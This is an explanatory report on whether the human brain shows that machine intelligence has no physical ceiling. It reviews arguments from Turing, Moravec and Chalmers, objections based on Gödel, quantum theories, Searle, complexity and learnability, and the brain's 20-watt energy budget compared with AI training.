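# The human brain as evidence against a permanent ceiling on machine intelligence

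## What is the argument from the brain, and what would it rule out?

The argument from the brain starts from the observation that a general intelligence already exists. The human brain is a physical organ that runs on about 20 watts and can learn languages, trades and sciences. If matter arranged in one way can do this, engineers should be able to get the same result by arranging matter in some other way. Computer scientists and philosophers have made versions of this argument since the early days of electronic computing, often in reply to people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to reach a limit it can never pass.

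Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The human brain is a physical system.
2. The human brain produces general intelligence.
3. What one physical system does, a manufactured system can in principle match.
4. So no law of nature sets a ceiling on machine intelligence below the human level.
5. So if AI progress stalled below that level, the cause would lie in the paradigm then in use and not in AI as such.

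In this report, the brain serves as an existence proof, a working example that shows a thing is possible but not how to make it or when anyone will. A ceiling is a level of ability that machines could not pass. A stall, which some writers call a plateau, is a period of years in which the general ability of the best AI systems stops improving. A paradigm is a broad way of building AI, and the present one is to train large neural networks on human text and then by trial and error. Human-level AI, which many sources call AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do, including learning new kinds of work.

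The argument concerns a possible future stall, since no general stall is visible in December 2026. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. He also points out that in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

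### Four possible ceilings

A prediction that AI will reach a ceiling means little until the forecaster says what would cause it. One possible cause is a law of nature that prevents any manufactured object, whatever its material, from thinking as well as a person does.

Digital hardware might still impose a ceiling on machine intelligence. Other kinds of machine could then equal the brain, but digital computers could not, or could do so only with more arithmetic than anyone can supply. Engineers count that arithmetic in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. Training is the long and expensive stage in which a computer adjusts a network's internal numbers until the network does its tasks well. Running is the later use of the finished network. A shortage of hardware could prevent either stage,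 and there could be enough hardware to run an AI but not enough to train it.

A single method might also level off. Networks that learn from human text could stop improving no matter how large they grew, while a different method surpassed them. And people might impose a ceiling because of cost, by law or by choice.

The argument from the brain rules out only a ceiling that physical law sets below the human level. A law that kept matter from producing human-level intelligence would have kept people from existing. A critic who accepts that the brain is physical could defend such a ceiling only by claiming that physical law allows this intelligence in things that grow but not in things that people make. No known law makes that distinction, and even if one did, people might still produce this intelligence by growing it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan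 Turing (1950) remarked that biologists could probably rear a complete person from a single cell, but that nobody would be inclined to call this constructing a thinking machine. Partly for that reason, he limited his own question to digital computers.

The brain alone is not enough evidence that digital computers can reach human-level intelligence. The argument must also assume that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for intelligence, on a scale that people can build. The brain gives no evidence against a ceiling on one particular method, such as training a network on text, because it shows only that some arrangement of matter reaches human-level intelligence. The argument also doesn't address limits set by cost, law or choice.

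This makes the fifth step stronger than the premises allow. If progress stopped, the cause might be the paradigm, but it might also be digital hardware as a class, a shortage of money or a treaty. The premises do imply that a different machine, method or policy could in principle remove the obstacle.

### Possible, discoverable, and by when

People who cite the brain often treat three claims as one: that a machine equal to it is possible, that people can find out how to build one, and that they will do so by some date. The brain is very strong evidence for the first claim. It gives some support to the second, because researchers have billions of working brains to study and know that evolution produced the design without foresight. It gives almost none to the third, because the date depends on how quickly computing power, ideas and money accumulate.

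Turing distinguished these claims more carefully than most of his successors. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he argued that a digital computer can replace any machine that takes in data and prints out results, because a programmer can make it calculate what the other machine would print and then print it. He called this property universality. If brains are a sort of machine, he reasoned, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He said this assumes that the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, at least in principle, and noted that the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this on quantum grounds. The computer also needs enough storage and speed. Turing guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester, unless engineers found better ways of storing information.

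On how to find the right programme, Turing agreed with the sceptics that "we do not at present know how this should be done". He compared the programmer to a man on a desert island who wants to write a treatise on family life on Mars, but cannot get enough paper and would not know what to put on it if he could. Turing regarded the lack of paper as a technical or financial problem and the lack of knowledge as more fundamental. He was inclined to think that someone would find the right programme, and he predicted, only as his opinion, that by the end of the century a questioner would find it extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's.

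Turing's 1950 paper contains the fuller case for universality. He described a class of "discrete-state machines", which jump between a finite number of definite states. A table can describe such a machine completely by listing the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine of this class by working through its table.

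Turing conceded that the nervous system does not belong to that class, because a small difference in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He replied by considering a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, a calculating device of the period. Asked for the value of pi, it would give a slightly inaccurate answer that no digital computer could predict exactly. But the computer could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, with sensible probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. To "match" the brain in the sense this argument requires, a machine must therefore be able to do the same kinds of thing equally well, but it need not predict what a particular brain will do next.

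Turing did not think he had proved his case. He wrote that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and described one of his best-known passages as a recitation that tends to produce belief. In that passage he compares the mind to an onion. Each function that science explains mechanically is a skin to strip off in search of the "real" mind, and perhaps the last skin has nothing inside it. He also estimated how long it would take to write the program. He expected a machine to need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in typed conversation. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to fill that storage, even if none of their work was discarded. He therefore proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

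### From birds to emulated brains

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, stated the existence proof explicitly and offered more than one. Octopuses and squid have large brains and image-forming eyes that evolved independently of those of vertebrates, and birds use other brain regions for some kinds of learning that mammals do with the cortex. These examples, he wrote, "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". That sentence contains all three claims, but the examples support some of them much better than others.

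Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that things heavier than air can fly long before anyone built an aeroplane, and early builders struggled because they lacked a strong enough engine. He thought AI similarly lacked computing power. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and he believed the industry could close the gap within a decade.

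John McCarthy, who ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec was a student, doubted most of this in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. Yet he thought existing computers could reach that level if someone programmed them well enough. Both men thought human-level AI was possible, but they disagreed about whether the obstacle was the hardware, as Moravec believed, or the method, as McCarthy did. The existence of birds and brains could not settle that disagreement.

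In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer pointed out that Moravec had put human-level robots forty years away in 1988 and that they were still forty years away in 1998, much like fusion power. Moravec's answer shows what an existence proof adds. Nobody has observed small-scale controlled fusion in nature, he said, so it might turn out to be astronomically difficult or impossible, but each human being is "direct evidence that intelligence can arise in a few Kilos of matter". Scale matters because the sun shows only that fusion is possible at the size of a star, which is little help in designing a power station, whereas the brain is already small and uses little energy. This argument did not help Moravec predict when human-level robots would arrive. He estimated another forty years, or less than thirty if younger developers were vigorous.

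The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the reasoning a formal shape. His larger subject was the possibility that machines will design better machines, which design better ones in turn, and for that he first had to show that human-level AI will exist. One of his supports is the emulation argument:

- (i) A human brain is a kind of machine.
- (ii) Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
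- (iii) A successful emulation would be an AI.
- (iv) So AI will exist before long, unless some "defeater" gets in the way.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Later writers usually speak of whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular scanned brain.

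Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine because every organ of the body appears to consist of parts that behave and interact according to laws, and the brain is no exception. He gives two reasons for thinking it can be emulated. Computers can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, and so can simulate anything those processes make up. Science also keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. The premise that an emulation would be an AI follows largely from the definitions, since a system that behaves roughly as a human brain does has human-level intelligence if behaviour is the measure.

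The argument is weakest on the capacity to emulate. A particle-by-particle simulation of a brain may be possible in principle and still need more computing than any civilisation would devote to it, so the appeal to microphysics supports only the possibility of emulation. The prediction that people will be able to do it before long depends on continued technical progress, which is a reasonable extrapolation but a different kind of evidence from the existence of brains. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and gave it somewhat better than even odds before 2100.

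Some philosophers and physicists deny that any computation could do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain exploits some unusual physical process, engineers could build devices that exploit it too. This reply preserves the conclusion that physics allows machine intelligence, but gives up the conclusion that digital hardware could achieve it. Others grant that a machine could behave as the brain does but doubt that it would have a mind. Chalmers answers that behaviour is enough for his purposes, since machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He takes most seriously the dualist view that something non-physical helps to steer the brain. He sees little evidence for it but does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

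Chalmers's "defeaters" correspond to the ceiling of cost, law or choice. They are disasters such as nuclear war, lack of interest, or active prevention, any of which could stop intelligent beings from using a capacity they have. Chalmers admits that the boundary is blurred, because one can describe a shortage of resources either as a circumstance that blocks a capacity or as a lack of the capacity. If progress stalls at a given level of ability, outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether researchers have run out of money or ideas.

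### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave the argument in its simplest form to graduating students at the University of Toronto in June 2025. In the extracts that Shimabukuro (2025) published, he predicts that AI will one day do everything people can do. He reasons that "the brain is a biological computer", so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. The Decoder, a news site, observed that he relied on intuition rather than technical detail. Calling the brain a computer already assumes the extra premise needed to apply the argument to digital hardware.

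Five months later Sutskever made a narrower and more useful version of the point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that AI models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, with no outside teacher scoring every move. People also learn mathematics and programming well, although these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. He said that a machine could be built to learn this way, and that the human case is "a proof that it can be done". He added that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could make the task harder.

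This version of the argument applies directly to stalls in progress. Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, which amounts to expecting diminishing returns from one recipe, and he pointed to people as evidence that a better recipe exists. In the same conversation, Patel reasoned that since humans and digital computers are both possible, a system that combines human learning with a computer's ability to merge many copies of itself should be possible. This does not follow from those two facts alone, because two things can each exist without anyone being able to combine them, and the inference again needs the premise that computers can do what brains do.

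Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also uses the brain as the standard for AGI. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" of general intelligence. Moravec's octopuses and crows do not meet this standard. Hassabis describes the brain as a biological approximation to a Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory. This links the brain to digital hardware, a step that Sutskever's one-line version leaves out. Hassabis considers it an open empirical question whether larger versions of present models will reach AGI, and he would not be surprised if a few more breakthroughs were necessary. McDowell (2026) reports that he told an audience at Stanford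 that in ten years people will realise they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

How much a stall would matter depends on how broadly one defines the paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander arranges the history of AI as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, to the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. If language models failed, researchers might have to return only to the most recent branching point. Alexander thinks that AGI will very likely use neural networks of some kind, since the brain is one. The brain gives this view some support, but artificial networks imitate real neurons only loosely, and what the brain shows about living networks may not apply to every artificial neural network.

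Even some writers who doubt the more dramatic forecasts accept the core of the argument. Williams, who describes himself as broadly sympathetic to scepticism about imminent superintelligence, holds that a responsible sceptic does not assume that human abilities rest on mysterious mechanisms that machines could not replicate. He disagrees with the forecasters about speed and scale.

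## Could the brain do something that no machine can?

Critics of the argument from the brain mostly attack its third step, the claim that a manufactured system can in principle match what another physical system does. Few of them deny that the brain is physical. They argue that it grasps truths no program can reach, exploits physics no computer can reproduce, or is too complex for anyone to model. Such an objection would establish a physical ceiling below the human level only if it limited what machines could do, not just what they could experience, and applied to all manufactured systems, not just digital computers.

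### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed list of assumptions with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never yields a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He showed how to build a sentence that means "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true.

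The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds:

1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so someone could write out its workings as a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, this system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
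4. So a person can do something that the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of a mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The same is true of a machine that adds such sentences automatically.

Most critics attack step 3. A person can prove only that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people were machines, they could not prove their own consistency or establish their own Gödel sentences. Hartley Rogers and Hilary Putnam raised this problem before Lucas published, according to Jason Megill's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about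 Gödel's Theorem* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Lucas answered that people contradict themselves only by mistake, and withdraw one of the two claims once they notice. He added that people must assume they are consistent to think at all. But that assumption may be false even if people cannot think without it. Paul Benacerraf raised a further difficulty in 1967. Whatever system a human mind embodies is probably so complicated that nobody could write out its Gödel sentence, so people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are. Lucas thought that other mathematicians, and computers, could help write out the sentence.

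The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and his 1994 version is meant to work without inspecting any particular machine. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So I know that F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though it is supposed to capture everything I can work out. The contradiction seems to show that no formal system captures my reasoning.

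David Chalmers objected to the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound", arguing that it leads to contradiction by itself. Drew McDermott appealed to the history of mathematics, where errors can go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later. Penrose replied that such mistakes are correctable and that only "unassailable" truths count, but McDermott found that term too vague to support the argument.

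Penrose's actual conclusion, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), is only that mathematicians do not rely on a "knowably sound" procedure. They might still rely on a computable procedure whose soundness they cannot know, or on one that is slightly unsound. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel inferred only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) reports that most philosophers and logicians do not find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose fully convincing, though they disagree about where the mistake lies.

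Lucas's objection concerns behaviour, since it names something that a machine cannot do. Even if he was right, the ceiling it implies is very high. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect. Turing had remarked that a person who catches out one machine in this way has won only a petty triumph, and Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. That is a fair answer for his purpose, but a forecast about AI is concerned with superiority. A machine that could not prove one peculiar sentence about itself could still do physics, medicine and almost all of mathematics.

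Lucas did not think his argument covered every artefact. He allowed that a construction of valves and relays, if complex enough, might answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then have called it a mind rather than a machine.

In 2026 AI systems solved several major open problems in mathematics, finding proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. Proof-checking programs verified some of these proofs line by line. The results undermine the popular version of Lucas's argument, in which research mathematics depends on a kind of insight that computation cannot supply. They don't refute Lucas's own argument, because a proof that a checker accepts is a derivation inside a formal system, which he said machines could produce, and no list of theorems can show that a machine lacks a Gödel sentence.

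### Quantum theories of the brain

Penrose inferred from the Gödel argument that some physical process in the brain does what no computation can. Known physics contains no such process, so he looked for one in the unfinished theory that would join quantum mechanics to gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process occurs in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Penrose and Hameroff suggested that the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions together, and that gravity makes each superposition collapse into one definite state once it grows large enough. In their theory, each collapse produces a moment of consciousness, and no algorithm could calculate which state results.

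Physicists' main objection is that brains are warm and wet. Contact with surrounding molecules destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence. In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and superpositions of a whole neuron firing and not firing about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, some ten billion times longer than the microtubule superpositions would last. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different superposition from the one in the theory, with the charges too far apart. Their own estimate was between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, still ten to a hundred times shorter than a nerve impulse, though they suggested that ordered water around the tubes might lengthen it.

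Penrose concedes that neurons fire in the ordinary classical way, so quantum events could matter only by adjusting the connections between them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the vision scientist Stanley Klein complained that Penrose names no adjustment that only quantum processes could make.

Two experiments from 2024 have given the theory's supporters some encouragement. Michael Wiest's group at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but a purely classical effect on the tubes would explain the delay equally well. Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues found that assembled microtubules re-emit more of the ultraviolet light they absorb than their separate proteins do. They attributed this to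 superradiance, in which many molecules emit light collectively. That is a quantum effect at room temperature, but nobody has shown that neurons use it to process information.

If neurons did use quantum effects, a digital computer could still calculate what standard quantum mechanics predicts they would do, although the amount of arithmetic may grow exponentially with the size of the system. Ordinary quantum effects could therefore make a brain very hard to emulate without making its behaviour uncomputable. Only Penrose's new physics would put the brain beyond digital computers altogether, and the case for that part of his view rests almost entirely on the Gödel argument. *A Note on the Lucas Argument* calls that argument fallacious and treats the idea of the brain as a quantum computer as a completely separate issue.

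The objection would not cover every artefact in either case. Evolution would have built a device out of protein and water that exploits the unusual physics at body temperature, which would give engineers an example to copy. Chalmers gave this reply in 2010.

### Simulating a mind and having one

Chalmers suspected that Penrose doubted AI mainly because it is hard to see how computation could produce inner experience. He thought microtubules didn't resolve this difficulty, because it is just as hard to see how quantum processes could produce experience. The philosopher John Searle had centred his own argument on that difficulty in 1980. He imagined a man locked in a room who knows no Chinese but has an English rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules the man passes out answers that a native speaker might have given, without understanding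 any of it. Searle compared running a program to simulating a rainstorm on a computer, which doesn't make anyone wet, and concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) disputes the comparison with rain, arguing that some emulations are the real thing, particularly when the process they reproduce is information processing. A simulated addition gives the actual sum, even though a simulated storm makes nothing wet. People still disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or addition.

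The dispute over Searle's Chinese room has little bearing on whether machine intelligence has a ceiling, because the thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. Searle's objection is that it does so without understanding. To derive a limit on ability from this, one would have to add that some tasks require consciousness and identify them. As Rapaport notes, Searle regarded human bodies, including brains, as machines. He also thought that a manufactured device with the same causal powers as the brain could think.

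### Too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), make a much more sweeping claim about behaviour. Landgrebe founded an AI company and Smith is a philosopher, and they hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Their reasons are mathematical:

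1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

A complex system in their sense depends on a long history, not just its last state or two, and averaging its behaviour over time or space loses essential information. Turbulent flow is one of their simpler examples. They compare hoping to build a general AI to hoping to build a perpetual motion machine. They argue that any mathematics that could overcome the obstacle would have to be a greater advance than calculus, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance will come.

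Rapaport replies that the third premise has two possible meanings. It may mean that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could exist. The conclusion follows only if no method could exist, but the evidence supports only the claim that nobody knows one now. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that an algorithm could decide whether any given program will eventually halt, which proved that no such algorithm can exist. Landgrebe and Smith cite the opinions of eminent physicists but offer no comparable proof.

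The first two premises look weaker still. Rapaport points out that there is no generic human brain to emulate, only a range of human abilities, and an AI needs only to fall within that range. People themselves get by in a complex world with incomplete models of it. Rapaport's example is self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith want them to have the kind of reliability that mathematical proof gives, but the sensible comparison is with human drivers' accident record.

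They argue that an approximate model would not be good enough because the errors in any approximation of a complex system grow exponentially. That is a serious problem for forecasting, but a machine need not forecast a particular brain. A weather simulation run two months ahead will not match the real weather, but its storms will still look and behave like storms. Turing drew the same distinction when he said that a digital computer could imitate a differential analyser but not predict it.

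The brain's origin also counts against the second premise. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of anything, and engineers train neural networks without a model of the skill they want. Landgrebe and Smith applied their argument to the training of neural networks, claiming that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Developers have since trained language models that hold long conversations on almost any subject. These models still make mistakes, and their success does not prove that machines can match people at everything, but it is strong evidence against the supposed obstacle.

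### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the psychologist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues concede far more to the argument from the brain than Landgrebe and Smith do. They grant that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with human-level intelligence is possible in principle. But they argue that finding such a program by learning from human data would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

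They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, present or future, and a suitable program definitely exists. The bar for success is very low. Write B for the set of all possible behaviours and B_s for those that a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia's program A has to satisfy

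Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program picks a human-like behaviour. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance. If ten behaviours out of a thousand would be appropriate, that probability is 1%. The term ε(n) is a margin above chance, where n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. She need not succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than that.

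Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They prove that it is intractable by linking it to an artificial puzzle, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives sample questions with their yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method and most computer scientists believe none exists.

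Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then feed it samples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect short program must exist, and if it kept failing, none does. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no fast method exists for the puzzle, the paper concludes that none exists for building human-like AI from data.

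Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof feeds her method samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that the puzzle has "no special connection to human cognition". A method that can learn human behaviour might fail on those samples, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern of this kind, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

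Guerzhoy points out that the proof works just as well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs used to test image recognition. Yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The same proof would also show that a machine cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that an arbitrary pattern lacks. For example, a person's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess. The proof's idealised conditions do not fix this problem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that these generous conditions make their version of the problem easier than the real one, but their version also requires the method to cope with any pattern at all, a difficulty the real problem may not have.

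Guerzhoy thinks repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. A repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. No method is best for every pattern, but one whose bias suits the problem can learn quickly where a blind search would take impractically long. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and whether it is remains an open mathematical question.

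The performance of language models since then is relevant to the theorem. Their basic task is to predict what a person will write next, and they do this far better than chance on text they have never seen. Van Rooij and colleagues expected AI systems to look impressive in casual use but fail rigorous tests, because their errors would multiply as situations became more complex. Van Rooij and Guest still held this view in 2026, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. But knowing how difficulty grows with size is not enough to determine the size at which learning becomes infeasible, so even a sound version of the theorem would not establish a date or level at which progress must stop.

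*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, a 2020 article co-written by van Rooij, points out that the problem of choosing a rational action in any possible situation has intractable special cases, and asks how people manage to act sensibly at all. Presumably they succeed because the situations they meet have structure, and because evolution and experience have fitted their brains to it. Every child also learns human-like behaviour from a limited sample of other people's behaviour. This shows that a learner with the right biases can succeed with such data, though a machine may lack those biases and find the task hard.

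### A body, a childhood and a society

A newborn baby has whatever biases evolution supplied but hardly any of the abilities that make people cite the brain as an example of general intelligence. Those abilities develop later and depend on more than the brain. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned young children from orphanages to foster families or to continued care in the institution. Charles Nelson and colleagues reported in 2007 that the fostered children scored higher on intelligence tests, so differences in upbringing had produced differences in intelligence, which is what the existence proof is about.

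Culture contributes at least as much. Rapaport remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the invention of calculus, although their descendants invented it. Their brains were much like ours, but they lacked number notation, writing, schools and the work of earlier mathematicians. Even trained adults usually need pen and paper for a long calculation because, as Guerzhoy notes, people have small working memories.

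Researchers who study embodied cognition go further and argue that thinking depends on having a body to move, feed and protect. Rapaport allows that the brain's regulation of the body might be involved in its thinking. It is less clear how much of a body a mind needs. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned language through touch, and later earned a university degree and wrote books. Her case suggests that a mind can do without some of the usual senses if it can still act on the world and communicate with other people.

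The brain's dependence on a body, a childhood and a society affects behaviour as well as experience, since a brain without an upbringing could do very little. But this doesn't imply that machines face a ceiling. These things are as physical as the brain, and engineers can give a machine sensors, limbs, teachers and a library. When Turing proposed building a child machine and educating it, he already assumed that the upbringing would be part of the work.

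Strictly, the existence proof is a brain that has spent many years in a body, among people who already had language and tools. Anyone who reasons from the brain to a particular way of building AI has to take that history into account. The teenager in Sutskever's example, who learns to drive in ten hours, has already spent some sixteen years seeing, moving and riding in cars. The ten hours are good evidence that a well-prepared learner can pick up a new skill quickly, but much weaker evidence that a machine could do so without that preparation.

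Language models learn from much of what people have written, but they have no childhood and, in most cases, no body. No human has ever learned from text alone, so we can't tell from the brain how far that method can go.

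## What do 20 watts show about the hardware a machine needs?

Physiologists have measured the brain's power use at about 20 watts. People usually cite this figure to show that a thinking machine could be small and cheap to run. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the brain gets so much computation out of so little power that ordinary chips will never match it.

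### From oxygen to watts

Physiologists estimate the brain's power use from its oxygen use. They subtract the oxygen content of the blood leaving the brain from that of the blood entering it, then multiply the difference by the rate of blood flow. *Where Is the Oxygen?* quotes Seymour Kety's classic result of about 3.5 ml of oxygen a minute per 100 grams of brain. *Cerebral Oxygen Delivery and Consumption in Brain-Injured Patients* gives 3.3 ml for healthy, awake people.

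An average adult brain weighs about 1.4 kg, according to the review article *Synapses*, and so uses some 46 to 49 ml of oxygen a minute. Almost all its energy comes from oxidising glucose. A mole of glucose releases about 2,800 kilojoules and takes up six moles of oxygen, or about 134 litres, which works out at roughly 20 joules per millilitre. So:

49 ml per minute × 20 J per ml = 980 J per minute ≈ 16 W

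The lower oxygen figure gives about 15 watts, so the usual "20 watts" is rounded up. Some authors use 10 or 12, but none of the arguments below depends on the difference. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its oxygen at rest.

Very little of this energy goes to computation. In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much. *Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on their work, defines communication as carrying information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. The rest of the 20 watts goes to other parts of the brain, to upkeep and to heat.

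Energy also limits how often neurons can fire. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites an estimate that an average rate above about three spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. No more than about 1% of neurons can be active at the same time.

Moving data is the main use of energy in computer chips too. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory. Fetching the numbers takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

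### Lifetimes, training runs and answers

A brain that runs at 20 watts for thirty years uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in six months. A commenter on the forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* used a similar calculation to argue that, since a very intelligent person's brain has needed at most 3 megawatt-hours, it must be possible to train an equally intelligent system with that much energy.

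Present methods use far more energy than a brain does. The companies with the leading models seldom publish how much energy training takes, but Meta published enough to estimate it for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model released in July 2024. Training took 30.84 million hours of work by GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing), each rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Although the model couldn't do everything a thirty-year-old can, training it took enough energy to run about 4,100 brains for thirty years.

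The comparison is very different once a model has been trained. A researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that a typical ChatGPT answer took about 0.3 watt-hours. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later corroborated the estimate and that Google reported a similar figure for Gemini. A brain running on 20 watts uses 0.3 watt-hours in 54 seconds, so a chatbot may well use less energy than a person's brain on a question that would take the person several minutes of thought. These figures are for short answers, however, and an AI agent that works on a problem for hours can use thousands of times as much energy.

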